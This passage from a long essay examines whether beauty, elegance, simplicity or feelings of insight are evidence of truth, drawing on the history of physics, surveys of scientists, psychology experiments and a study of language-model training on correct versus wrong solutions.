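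Werner Heisenberg told Einstein something similar in 1926. He said that if nature leads physicists to mathematical forms of "great simplicity and beauty", they can't help thinking the forms are true. He admitted that he was using an aesthetic criterion of truth.

Such a criterion would be most useful where experiments are hard to interpret. McAllister (1996) points out in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* that a true theory can seem to fail a test because of a mistaken assumption about the apparatus or the conditions, and that a false theory can pass every test run so far. Dirac was willing to use beauty in both cases. He said that if a well-confirmed observation had contradicted general relativity, he would have blamed some secondary feature of how physicists had applied the theory. Whether that would have been reasonable depends on whether beautiful theories have turned out to be right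 more often than ugly ones.

### How scientists acquire their taste

McAllister thinks that scientists learn what to find beautiful from what has worked, a process he calls the aesthetic induction. A community first judges its theories by ordinary standards, such as agreement with data. It then comes to value each feature of those theories, such as a kind of symmetry, according to how well the theories with that feature have done. Montano (2013), in *Beauty in science*, writes this as

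**W = C × D**

where W is how much the community values a feature, D is the past success of the theories that had it, and C is a constant. Finally, scientists favour new theories whose features they have come to value. McAllister says that they mostly do all this without noticing.

Taste formed in this way lags behind recent successes. Suppose physicists know of ten theories based on mechanical models, eight of which succeeded, and ten abstract theories, two of which succeeded, so they value mechanical models at 0.8 and abstractness at 0.2. An abstract theory then succeeds where a mechanical one fails. The values change only to 8/11 and 3/11, or 0.73 and 0.27, so the next mechanical theory will still seem much more attractive than the next abstract one. Physicists would prefer abstract theories only after seven such results in a row.

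In the nineteenth century, mechanical explanations of heat, fluids and light worked well, and in 1884 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. James Clerk Maxwell had already modelled the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, with wheels and vortices. But as physicists learned more about electromagnetism, the models became so intricate that they hindered their work. Maxwell eventually stopped looking for mechanical models, and in 1892 Hendrik Lorentz developed a theory of the electron that didn't treat the electromagnetic field as a mechanical system.

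McAllister defines a scientific revolution as a break with an established taste. It happens when theories with unfamiliar features succeed faster than scientists' tastes can adjust, so some scientists abandon the old standards while others defend them. By this definition, Kepler's elliptical orbits and quantum theory were revolutionary, but Copernicus's Sun-centred system and Einstein's relativity were not, because they suited the tastes of their time.

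### What a learned taste is worth as evidence

If McAllister is right, a scientist who finds a new theory beautiful is responding to its resemblance to theories that have worked. This response can be evidence for the theory if the resemblance matters in the new case. But it isn't independent of those theories' track record, so a physicist who already knows how theories with a certain symmetry have fared learns nothing more from finding the symmetry beautiful. Admiration that begins after a theory has succeeded isn't evidence for it, since the success may have caused the admiration.

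McAllister rejects the argument that true theories must be beautiful because nature is symmetrical and a true theory will share its symmetry. A true theory of snowflakes would report that they have six-fold symmetry, but the theory itself wouldn't need to have it. The argument is also often circular. Physicists believe that electromagnetic phenomena have certain symmetries because Maxwell's equations imply them, so they can't cite those symmetries as a reason to believe the equations.

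This leaves the empirical question of whether theories with some particular feature have succeeded more often. In 1996 McAllister saw "little evidence" that anyone had found such a feature in any branch of science. O'Loughlin and McCallum, in *The aesthetics of theory selection and the logics of art*, quote his similar 1998 verdict that the evidence was "at present scarce".

McAllister still defends the aesthetic induction as a policy. He argues that if no feature of theories is linked to success, no method will find one, and if some feature is, learning from the record is at least as likely to find it as any other method. Fu, in *Beauty Leads to Truth*, objects that a community that follows a false pattern can spend years on the wrong theories.

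In *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, Kuipers tries to show when a learned taste would help scientists find true theories. He starts from the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In an informal test, he showed an audience of 30 the opening of a television series. Of those who had seldom or never watched the series, 40% found it particularly beautiful, compared with 80% of those who had watched the series several times. Kuipers suggests that scientists likewise grow fond of features that recur in successful theories. Fondness that comes from familiarity is not evidence of truth, but scientists also come to expect theories with those features to succeed, and this expectation may be reliable.

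To connect the expectation with truth, Kuipers treats a theory as a list of the possibilities it allows. A theory is closer to the truth than its rival if it allows every real possibility the rival allows and at least one more, but only some of the rival's impossibilities. Suppose planets can move only in circles and ellipses. Theory A allows circles, spirals and squares, while theory B allows circles, ellipses and spirals. B is closer to the truth because it adds the ellipses and drops the squares. Neither B's orbits nor the real ones have corners, so astronomers who like smooth curves would rightly move from A to B. But astronomers who like perfect circles would prefer a theory that allowed only circles, even to the true one.

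So beauty leads towards the truth if the truth happens to have the features that scientists have learned to like. Kuipers accepts this condition and advises scientists to be more cautious with aesthetic criteria than with empirical ones.

### Successes that stayed ugly

The aesthetic induction implies that scientists will come to like any feature that enough successful theories share. Montano points out that some features stay unpopular however often work that has them succeeds. Mathematicians have long used proofs by cases, which split a problem into parts and settle each in turn. Euler and Gauss got important results this way, but mathematicians still tend to dislike the method. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They needed a computer to check almost 2,000 cases, and their proof remains the standard example of ugly mathematics.

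The Standard Model of particle physics is a similar case. It describes every known force except gravity and is one of the most successful theories in science, but many physicists call it ugly because it sticks together separate theories of three forces. Ivanova adds in *Aesthetic Values in Science* that quantum mechanics has had the same reception.

Other examples support McAllister. Mathematicians disliked negative and imaginary numbers at first but later came to admire them. Success seems to shape some tastes and not others, so we can't assume that a scientist's sense of beauty is a good summary of what has worked.

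Montano also denies that the aesthetic induction is really an induction. Scientists would be reasoning inductively if they expected the next symmetrical theory to succeed because earlier ones did, but a community can grow fonder of symmetry without inferring anything or expecting the next theory to succeed.

The philosopher Cain Todd doubts that these judgments are really about beauty. As O'Loughlin and McCallum explain, he suspects that a scientist who calls a theory beautiful is often just judging how well it does its job. If so, anyone who counts both the theory's beauty and its explanatory power as evidence may be counting the same evidence twice.

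### Unity and consistency

Nicholas Maxwell (2004), in *Comprehensibility rather than Beauty*, replaces beauty with one requirement, that a theory should help to show a unified world. He argues that science couldn't work without this requirement. Newton's law of gravity has endless rivals that fit all the existing data. One matches Newton's law until midnight tonight and is different afterwards. Another makes an exception for pairs of thousand-ton gold spheres in empty space. Scientists ignore such theories without testing them, and Maxwell concludes that they assume the universe is comprehensible. He wants them to state this assumption openly so that they can criticise and improve it.

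A demand for unity could have guided physicists through all the great revolutions in physics, whereas McAllister's learned taste is conservative and a revolution breaks with it. Maxwell points out that these revolutions all brought more unity. Newton used one theory for falling bodies and planets, James Clerk Maxwell joined electricity, magnetism and light, and Einstein joined gravity with space and time.

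But the argument from absurd rivals supports only a weak preference for unified theories. Physicists can dismiss the gold spheres without having a reason to prefer the more unified of two serious theories. Maxwell's list of revolutions also leaves out the unifying theories that failed.

Fu defends the narrower claim that ugly theories are false, where "ugly" means mathematically inconsistent. An inconsistent theory implies both a statement and its denial. Fu finds the usual defences of this claim weak. One is that in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, which would make an inconsistent theory useless. But physicists have used such theories successfully. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom treated energy as continuous in some places and as coming in fixed amounts in others, and physicists got good predictions by keeping the two assumptions apart. Another defence is that nobody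 has observed a contradiction in nature, but this doesn't help because scientists choose consistent descriptions for whatever they observe.

Fu thinks that only the historical record can justify the claim without circular reasoning. Inconsistent theories have been less successful than the consistent theories that replaced them, as Bohr's model was less successful than quantum mechanics. But most new theories in science do better than the ones they replace, whether or not the old theory was inconsistent. To show that consistency made the difference, we would have to compare these cases with replacements of theories that were already consistent. Even if Fu is right, most people mean much more by beauty than consistency, and many false theories are consistent.

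### Kepler, Einstein and Dirac

Johannes Kepler proposed a beautiful theory that was wrong and an ugly one that was right. In 1596 he tried to explain why there were six planets, the number then known. There are exactly five regular solids, which are shapes such as the cube whose faces are identical regular polygons. Kepler placed one in each of the five gaps between the planets' spheres, with the cube between Saturn and Jupiter. A sphere drawn around a cube is 1.73 times as wide as the sphere that just fits inside it, and Saturn is on average about 1.8 times as far from the Sun as Jupiter. For the tetrahedron, between Jupiter and Mars, the figures are 3 and 3.4. The match was close enough to be encouraging, but the theory was wrong. In 1781 William Herschel discovered a seventh planet, Uranus, and there is no sixth regular solid to fill the extra gap.

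Kepler later tried to fit a circular orbit to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. His best attempt was wrong by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, and in 1609 he published an ellipse instead. Kuipers notes that astronomers then found ellipses less beautiful than circles because ellipses are more complicated, whereas people now find them at least as beautiful. Kepler's own sense of beauty didn't lead him to give up his wrong theory of nested solids, and he published a new edition of the book on it in 1621.

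General relativity is the favourite example of a theory whose beauty showed that it was true. Einstein completed it in 1915, and it explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. In 1919 Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse and found roughly what general relativity predicted. Einstein once dismissed a ten per cent disagreement between the theory and a measurement of this effect, saying that what mattered was how much the theory simplified the basis of physics. Later measurements agreed with the theory, so his confidence was justified in this case.

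Lorentz wrote, more carefully, that every lover of the beautiful must wish the theory to be true, which allows that it might be beautiful and false. Dirac's statement that its beauty gave him "an overpowering belief" in its foundations appeared in 1980, six decades after the eclipse. By then the theory had passed many tests, so it is hard to know how much of his confidence came from its beauty.

Dirac's own 1928 equation for the electron is perhaps his best evidence. It combined quantum mechanics with special relativity and accounted for the electron's spin without a separate assumption. It also had puzzling solutions with negative energy. Dirac kept the equation and first suggested that these solutions were related to protons. Other physicists showed that the particle would need the same mass as an electron, and in 1931 Dirac predicted a new particle. Carl Anderson found it, the positron,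 in cosmic rays the following year. Dirac was right to trust the equation, but it had already explained known facts about the electron, so he wasn't relying on beauty alone.

The same taste misled Dirac about quantum electrodynamics, the later theory of how light and matter interact. By the end of the 1940s its predictions agreed with measurements to within a few parts per million. But the calculations produced infinities, which physicists replaced with finite quantities by a procedure that broke the normal rules of mathematics. Dirac told Freeman Dyson in 1950 that he might have thought the new ideas correct "if they had not been so ugly". He also disliked Heisenberg's nonlinear spinor theory for its lack of mathematical beauty, but physicists have since abandoned that theory.

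### Supersymmetry and *Lost in Math*

Supersymmetry is a more recent test of physicists' taste. This proposed symmetry gives every known type of particle a partner with a different spin. Many physicists admired its mathematics and also hoped it would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. In the Standard Model, the Higgs boson's mass depends on two very large quantities that nearly cancel, the kind of coincidence physicists call "unnatural". The partners would remove the need for this coincidence if they weren't much heavier than the Higgs boson, so many physicists expected to find them at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva.

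The collider's experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012, but by 2025 they had found no partner particles. In the simplest versions of the theory, they had ruled out partners of the gluon, the particle that carries the strong nuclear force, with masses up to more than 2,000 times that of a proton. CERN planned to stop the collider in mid-2026 for an upgrade lasting about four years, during which physicists would finish analysing the data they had.

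Supersymmetry could still be true if the partners are too heavy for the collider to produce. But very heavy partners wouldn't explain the Higgs boson's mass as well, which was a large part of the reason to expect them. A theory that allows its particles to have almost any mass also gains less support from a correct prediction, like the coin of unknown bias in the previous section.

In her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that new experiments in fundamental physics take so long that theorists have to work without fresh data and fall back on beauty. Supersymmetry is one of her leading examples. Scientific American's *Beauty Does Not Equal Truth, in Physics or Elsewhere* describes her account of how physicists from Henri Poincaré to Steven Weinberg have recommended beauty as a guide. In her view, it has become a bias shared by the whole community, so physicists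 keep working on similar ideas after they have stopped being productive.

She also criticises the argument from naturalness. To call a near-cancellation improbable, a physicist needs to know how probable each possible value was. As Fu explains, physicists typically assume that all values within some range are equally likely. But they can observe only one universe, so they can't measure how often a given value would occur.

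Defenders of naturalness reply that it is more than a matter of taste because it has led to successful predictions. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used related reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark, shortly before experimenters found the first particles containing one. This example shows that such arguments can work, but not how often they do, and one now seems to have failed in the case of the Higgs boson.

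In his 1992 book *Dreams of a Final Theory*, Steven Weinberg defended physicists' taste by comparing a physicist to a horse trainer who looks at a racehorse and calls it beautiful. The trainer has learned from seeing many horses which kinds win races, so the judgment is partly about whether the horse is likely to win. The comparison explains how a sense of beauty could be reliable, but a trainer sees hundreds of horses lose, while a physicist may see only a few fundamental theories tested in a whole career.

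Jakob Schwichtenberg, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of beauty in science*, thinks beauty misleads physicists when they turn it into a formal rule, such as a demand for more symmetry. There are infinitely many ways to make the Standard Model more symmetrical, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. One of them, called SU(5), combines the model's three forces into one. Its simplest version predicted that protons would decay at a rate that experiments in the 1980s could detect, but those experiments found no decays. Schwichtenberg may be right to distinguish a formal rule from an informal sense of beauty, but the informal sense is harder to test, because a failure can always be blamed on the physicist's poor sense of beauty.

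### Why famous cases don't give a likelihood ratio

More examples are easy to find on either side. Before his 1884 lecture, Thomson had proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether. The physicist Oliver Lodge wrote in 1883 that the theory was so beautiful that it almost "deserves to be true", but physicists later abandoned it. Ivanova gives another beautiful failure, the Kaluza–Klein theory, which used an extra dimension of space to unify gravity with electromagnetism. John Dalton, one of the founders of atomic chemistry, assumed that elements combine in the simplest proportions, so he gave water the formula HO instead of H₂O.

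| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Admired early on | General relativity, Dirac's equation | Nested solids, vortex atom, Kaluza–Klein theory |
| Disliked early on | Kepler's ellipses, quantum electrodynamics | Heisenberg's nonlinear spinor theory |

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the number of theories in each of these four groups, and nobody has counted them. Ivanova concludes that arguments from the historical record won't settle the matter, because people can use it to argue for either side. The science writer Philip Ball likewise regards beauty's successes as anecdotal, according to Scientific American's *Truth and beauty in science*.

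Adding more famous cases wouldn't solve the problem, because success affects both which theories people remember and which they find beautiful. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 100 succeed, and at the time they find half of the successes and half of the failures beautiful. The likelihood ratio is 1, so beauty is no evidence of success. Over the next century, 30 of the 50 ugly successes come to seem beautiful, as Kepler's ellipses did, and 150 of the 450 beautiful failures stop seeming beautiful. A historian who relies on modern taste will find beauty in 80% of the successes and 33% of the failures, a likelihood ratio of 2.4.

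Forgetting failed theories makes beauty's record look even better. If people forget nine in ten failures, beautiful or not, the historian's ratio stays at 2.4. But only 30 beautiful failures remain alongside 80 beautiful successes, so beautiful theories seem to succeed 73% of the time, compared with 10% when scientists first proposed them. If people forget beautiful failures more readily than ugly ones, the ratio rises as well.

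Scientists also filter theories before anyone else sees them. Poincaré thought that a scientist's aesthetic sense acts as a "delicate sieve" that lets through only the most appealing ideas the mind produces. If he was right, the ugly ideas scientists discarded are missing from the record, and nobody knows how many were true. Beautiful theories may also attract more people to develop and test them, which gives them more chances to succeed.

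Even deciding what counts as a success is difficult. BSPS's *Aesthetics in Science* gives Newtonian mechanics as an appealing theory that turned out to be false, though engineers still rely on it. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether a theory has to be true or only make useful predictions. To count successes and failures properly, researchers would have to define success in advance, include forgotten theories, and use judgments of beauty that scientists made before they knew the results.

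A large survey asked scientists what they believe about beauty, though it can't replace such a count. According to CFCUL's *A beautiful quest*, the researchers surveyed 3,442 physicists and biologists in the United States, Britain, Italy and India, and interviewed 215 of them. Theos' *Beauty is truth* explains that they presented it as a study of work and well-being to avoid attracting mainly scientists who care about beauty. The Templeton Religion Trust funded the study.

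USC Dornsife's *Beauty in Science* reports that 27% of surveyed scientists agreed that beautiful mathematics is a guide to truth, while 34% disagreed. Only 23% agreed that elegant theories are more likely to be correct than inelegant ones, and 39% disagreed. Physicists were more likely than biologists to agree with each statement, but most physicists did not agree with either.

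## Do people's feelings of elegance predict correctness?

Experiments can test whether people's feelings predict correctness more directly than surveys can, because researchers can choose questions whose answers they already know. Psychologists have done this with sums, word puzzles and trivia. The main studies of mathematicians have asked them only what they find beautiful, and included no wrong proofs for comparison.

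### What mathematicians mean by "elegant"

The mathematician Michael Atiyah said that elegance is "more or less synonymous with simplicity". Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested whether mathematicians use the words that way. They emailed mathematics departments in the United States and got replies from 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students. Each person rated how accurately 80 adjectives described a particular proof they had recently read or refereed.

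Inglis and Aberdein then looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. They found four largely independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful", "elegant", "striking" and "ingenious" belonged to aesthetics. "Simple" was at the low end of intricacy, opposite "dense" and "difficult". "Careful" and "rigorous" belonged to precision.

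The table shows how ratings for some adjectives correlated with ratings for "beautiful". A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings put the proofs in the same order, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Polished | 0.40 |
| Rigorous | 0.22 |
| Accurate | 0.21 |
| Simple | 0.08 |

"Elegant" and "simple" correlated at only 0.15, so Atiyah's remark doesn't describe how these mathematicians used the words. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people link beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember and so come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one.

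The low figure for "accurate" matters more here. Mathematicians who found a proof beautiful were only slightly more likely to call it accurate, and "beautiful" correlated more strongly with "polished" than with "accurate". But people had chosen these proofs from papers and books, so most were probably correct. If nearly all the proofs are accurate, accuracy ratings can't vary much, so they will correlate weakly with anything else. Inglis and Aberdein also point out that mathematicians don't regard an invalid argument as a proof, so it can't be a beautiful proof. Nobody checked the proofs, so the accuracy ratings record only the mathematicians' impressions.

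### Do people agree about beauty?

If two mathematicians disagree about which proofs are elegant, their judgments can't both be good evidence of correctness. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) describes a later study in which Inglis and Aberdein found a lot of disagreement. In that study, 112 mathematicians rated a proof from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection named after Paul Erdős's imaginary book of the best proofs. About 60% scored it below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale and 32% above. When Inglis and Aberdein repeated the study with 203 mathematicians, they told half of them where the proof came from. Pure mathematicians who knew the source rated the proof higher than those who didn't, but applied mathematicians showed no such difference.

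Sa and colleagues suspected that the rating scales had caused some of the disagreement, since one person's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4. They showed people two equations at a time and asked which was more beautiful. 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates each judged 20 pairs drawn from a list of 20 equations. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. The British and Chinese mathematicians' scores had a correlation of 0.85. In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, and the scores from two random halves of the group had a correlation of 0.64.

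These figures compare averages over a dozen or more people, and a single person's judgment is less stable. Sa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations twice, two or three weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61.

Sa and colleagues also found that British mathematicians preferred shorter equations. Ten extra characters lowered an equation's beauty score by nearly a quarter of the range between the best and the worst. The undergraduates had a similar preference, but the trend among the Chinese mathematicians was weak enough to be due to chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict Inglis and Aberdein, because character count measures syntactic simplicity, whereas a mathematician who calls a proof "simple" may mean that it is easy to follow or uses nothing advanced.

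People with little mathematical training also agree to some extent. Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, ran three online studies with about 300 people each. Participants read four short arguments, including one that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them off. In the first study they rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings, and in the second they did the same with piano music. The average ratings were clearly not random. In Scientific American's *Comparing Beauty in Math and Art*, Inglis called the results counterintuitive but "very persuasive". But individuals agreed much less than the averages suggest. The typical person's ranking correlated with everyone else's average at 0.22 for the paintings and 0.09 for the music.

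In the third study, people rated the arguments and paintings for beauty and nine other qualities. Elegance was by far the best predictor of an argument's beauty rating. When two arguments had the same ratings for everything else, an extra point for elegance went with 0.68 extra points for beauty, compared with 0.10 for profundity and 0.05 for simplicity.

Johnson and Steinerberger deliberately used only valid arguments, so that differences in beauty couldn't come from differences in truth. Earlier researchers had found that people give similar answers when asked how satisfying an explanation is and how likely it is to be true, and may be substituting one question for the other. But without invalid arguments for comparison, Johnson and Steinerberger's data can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Neither can the data from Inglis and Aberdein or Sa and colleagues. To calculate one, researchers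 would have to give mathematicians a mixture of sound and faulty proofs, collect their judgments of elegance before they had checked the steps, and count how many proofs of each kind they called elegant.

### Sudden insight and right answers

The closest thing to such a count comes from research on "aha" moments, when an answer arrives suddenly and feels right. This feeling isn't the same as finding an argument elegant, but both can come before any careful check. Psychologist Carola Salvi says in Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that the common trust in insights could be a fallacy, because people tend to report the insights that worked and neglect the others. The historical record of beautiful theories has the same bias.

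In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (2016), Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues gave people puzzles, asked whether they had reached each solution by insight or by analysis, and counted every answer. In one common puzzle, the remote associates task, people see three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and look for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). According to Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis*, people had 15 seconds per problem, and 93.7% of their insight answers were correct, compared with 78.3% of their analytic ones. Insight answers were correct more often in each of Salvi and colleagues' experiments. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* lists the tasks as remote associates, anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmented line drawings, and adds that other researchers have found the same effect with magic tricks.

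*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports a larger test, in which about 430 people did remote associates and two other word puzzles, TriBond and LocBond. The last column of the table is a rough likelihood ratio for insight, assuming half of all answers came by insight.

| Task | Insight answers correct | Analytic answers correct | Approximate likelihood ratio |
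|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues' puzzles | 93.7% | 78.3% | 2.4 |
| Remote associates, larger test | 63.4% | 37.6% | 1.7 |
| LocBond | 63.4% | 33.8% | 1.8 |
| TriBond | 38.1% | 18.9% | 1.5 |

The feeling of insight was therefore evidence of correctness on every task, but fairly weak. On TriBond, 62% of the answers that came with an "aha" were still wrong, because the puzzles were hard and few answers were right, with or without an "aha".

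Salvi and colleagues think that insights do better because they come all at once, after the mind has finished working on the problem unconsciously, while someone reasoning step by step can offer a half-finished guess when time runs short. In line with this, analytic thinking led to relatively more wrong answers and fewer timeouts than insight did. If this explanation is right, insight did well partly because it was compared with hurried analysis, and it might have no such advantage over a mathematician with time to work through every line. Remote associates problems are also very easy to check. A person who thinks of "cheese" can try it with all three words in a second or two, so some of the "aha" may come from seeing that the answer fits.

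Studies disagree on whether confident feelings go with right answers. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, note that the psychologist Janet Metcalfe found that people felt very close to a solution just before giving a plausible but wrong one. Webb and colleagues suggest that findings may conflict because studies use different tasks, or because some measure insight on a scale and others as a yes or no.

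*The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task in the same 100 people, who rated their feelings of insight from 0 to 10. On remote associates, a type of word problem, each extra point of insight nearly doubled the odds that an answer was correct, which would raise a 50% chance to 66%. In the other task, people thought of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and two independent judges scored the ideas. The average within-person correlation between insight and performance was 0.59 for the word problems but only 0.16 for the creative uses. People didn't allow for this weaker link when they judged their own ideas. With each extra point of insight, they rated their idea 0.27 points more creative on a five-point scale, while the judges rated it only 0.08 points higher.

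McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed diaries in which 45 physicists and 53 professional writers had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. Six months later, the writers' average rating of their "aha" ideas had fallen from 5.07 to 4.59 out of 7, while the physicists' had risen from 3.98 to 4.45. The physicists' ratings of their other ideas also rose, from 3.16 to 3.80, so the increase was not specific to "aha" ideas. They were also rating how creative the ideas were, and a creative idea in physics can be false.

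### Feelings that come from somewhere else

In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues used anagrams to test whether a feeling of insight itself makes people believe a claim, since solving an anagram has no bearing on whether the claim is true. They showed 300 people some claims with a word to unscramble, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals", and others with every word in plain view. People gave higher truth ratings to claims whose anagram they had solved, even when the claims were false. The effect was strongest when solving the anagram gave them an "aha" moment, at 0.63 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized.

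Unscrambling the word "lithium" doesn't help anyone decide whether lithium is the lightest metal. The "aha" reliably indicated that the reader had found the right word, but people seem to have taken it as a sign that the whole sentence was true.

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) tested 3,000 people, including those in a direct replication, with claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed". Again, people rated the claims as truer when they had solved an anagram and felt an "aha". Unlike the facts in the earlier experiment, which the researchers could check, these claims can't be scored as right or wrong, so this experiment measured only belief.

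Symmetry can have a similar effect. *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008) reports two experiments in which people saw additions made of dots and had to decide quickly whether the total was right. They accepted more sums when the dots formed symmetrical patterns, whether or not the sums were correct. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, people would have accepted more of the correct sums and fewer of the wrong ones.

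If symmetry makes people accept more sums, both correct and wrong, their acceptance can become a slightly weaker sign that a sum is correct. For example, suppose people accept 70% of correct sums and 30% of wrong ones when the dot patterns are irregular, and 80% and 40% when they are symmetrical. If half of all the sums are correct, an accepted sum has a 70% chance of being right with irregular dots and a 67% chance with symmetrical ones.

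### Why ease can feel like truth

Reber and colleagues connect their result with processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. Symmetrical patterns, familiar sentences and clear print are all easy to take in. On this account, people notice the ease but not its source, and they may experience it as beauty, truth or both.

Processing fluency, the ease with which people process information, could explain why such feelings are often right. Most people have seen "7 × 8 = 56" far more often than "7 × 8 = 54", so the correct version comes more easily, and people who rely on that ease will usually choose it. An answer that suddenly fits all three words of a puzzle may feel right for much the same reason. But symmetrical dots or a solved anagram can produce the same feeling, even though the ease they create has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

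Suppose that 60% of true statements and 30% of false ones are easy to read, so that ease has a likelihood ratio of 2. An editor then picks half of the statements at random and makes them all easy to read, without changing whether they are true. Across all the statements, 80% of the true ones and 65% of the false ones are now easy, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. A reader who knew which statements the editor had rewritten could ignore their ease and still get a ratio of 2 from the rest, but readers seldom know why a sentence is easy to read.

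Expertise may help, since mathematicians and beginners find different things easy. But it could also make matters worse, because experts will find a false step especially easy to accept if it resembles many true ones. The next section discusses perplexity, a quantity in language models that is comparable to this ease.

### Fewer causes

Elegance also involves doing a lot with a little, and people tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked 48 students to act as doctors on an alien planet. In one version, an alien had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One syndrome caused both symptoms, while two other conditions caused only one each. Of the students given this version, 96% chose the syndrome as the most satisfying explanation.

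Choosing the syndrome isn't necessarily a bias. If each disease independently affects one alien in ten, 10% of aliens have the syndrome but only 1% have both of the other diseases. Of the students who chose the syndrome, 39% justified the choice by saying it was more probable.

In the next experiment, Lombrozo told people how common each disease was. They chose the two-disease explanation only when it was about four times as probable as the single disease. Suppose that one alien in 100 has the single disease and three in 100 have both of the others. Someone who still chooses the single disease will be wrong about three times in four. In terms of description length, the factor of four is a two-bit penalty for the second disease, added to the improbability already reflected in the figures people were given.

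People who chose the simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate afterwards how common the disease in it was. But in a fourth experiment, where the probabilities were unambiguous, people could overcome their preference for simplicity and choose the complex explanation. This suggests that they use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't know or don't fully trust. Lombrozo's first experiment had no right answer to compare people's choices with, but in the later ones the disease rates showed which explanation was more likely.

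*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that the preference depends on how causes and effects are arranged. In a study of 544 adults, it was strongest when people chose between one cause and two to explain two separate effects, as in the alien example. It was modest when they chose between one cause and two joint causes to explain a single effect, and in another arrangement they preferred the complex explanation.

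Johnson, Valenti and Keil propose in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. Bayesian reasoning requires both prior probability and fit to the evidence, so each habit is sensible up to a point. In their review *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) report that Johnson and colleagues found that people favoured simple explanations more for physical systems than for social ones.

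The same review describes a study by Zemla and colleagues of everyday explanations, some of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for things to be explained in plain terms. Readers gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer, included more causes, or seemed to be written by experts. This suggests that human graders, the usual baseline for AI graders, may reward length as well as simplicity. Because readers were rating quality, the study doesn't show whether the longer explanations were more often true.

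## Do language models prefer simple answers, and does that favour true ones?

A language model learns by predicting text, and better predictions allow the text to be compressed further. The higher the probability a model gives the next word, the fewer bits a program needs to store that word.

This gives some reason to hope that training favours truth. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 wrong answers to algebra problems, each with one of 16 equally likely slips. The slips can't be predicted from the problems, so a model needs four bits to store each one and 4,000 to store them all. If the answers are correct, a model that stores the rules of algebra can reproduce all 1,000 with few additional bits. But if every wrong answer follows one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, the model only has to store that rule, which is no longer than the true one. Solomonoff's prior, which halves a hypothesis's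 weight for each extra bit, would give the two rules almost the same weight.

### Training on contradictory answers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this idea on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

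The obvious test is whether a model finds the correct solution more probable than a wrong one, but this can be misleading. Suppose a slip can take ten forms, and a model simply copies the frequencies in its training text. It gives the correct solution 50% and each slip 5%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead added up the probability of every slip that could have occurred:

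**share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + total P(all possible wrong solutions)]**

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the slips can take.

| Model size (parameters) | Share for correct solutions, random slips | Share for correct solutions, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
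| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models had a modest preference for correct solutions over random slips, about 1.4 to 1. The usual tests would have exaggerated this effect. When Krestnikov compared each correct solution with only the wrong one from the training text, the correct solution's share was 77.6%, and it won 87.4% of the comparisons. On a second set of problems, each with only one solution, the share was 59.4% at the same model size.

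The smaller models' low figures don't mean that they preferred errors. Even after training on correct solutions alone, the smallest model gave correct ones only 64% of the probability on a similar measure and spread the rest over answers it had never seen.

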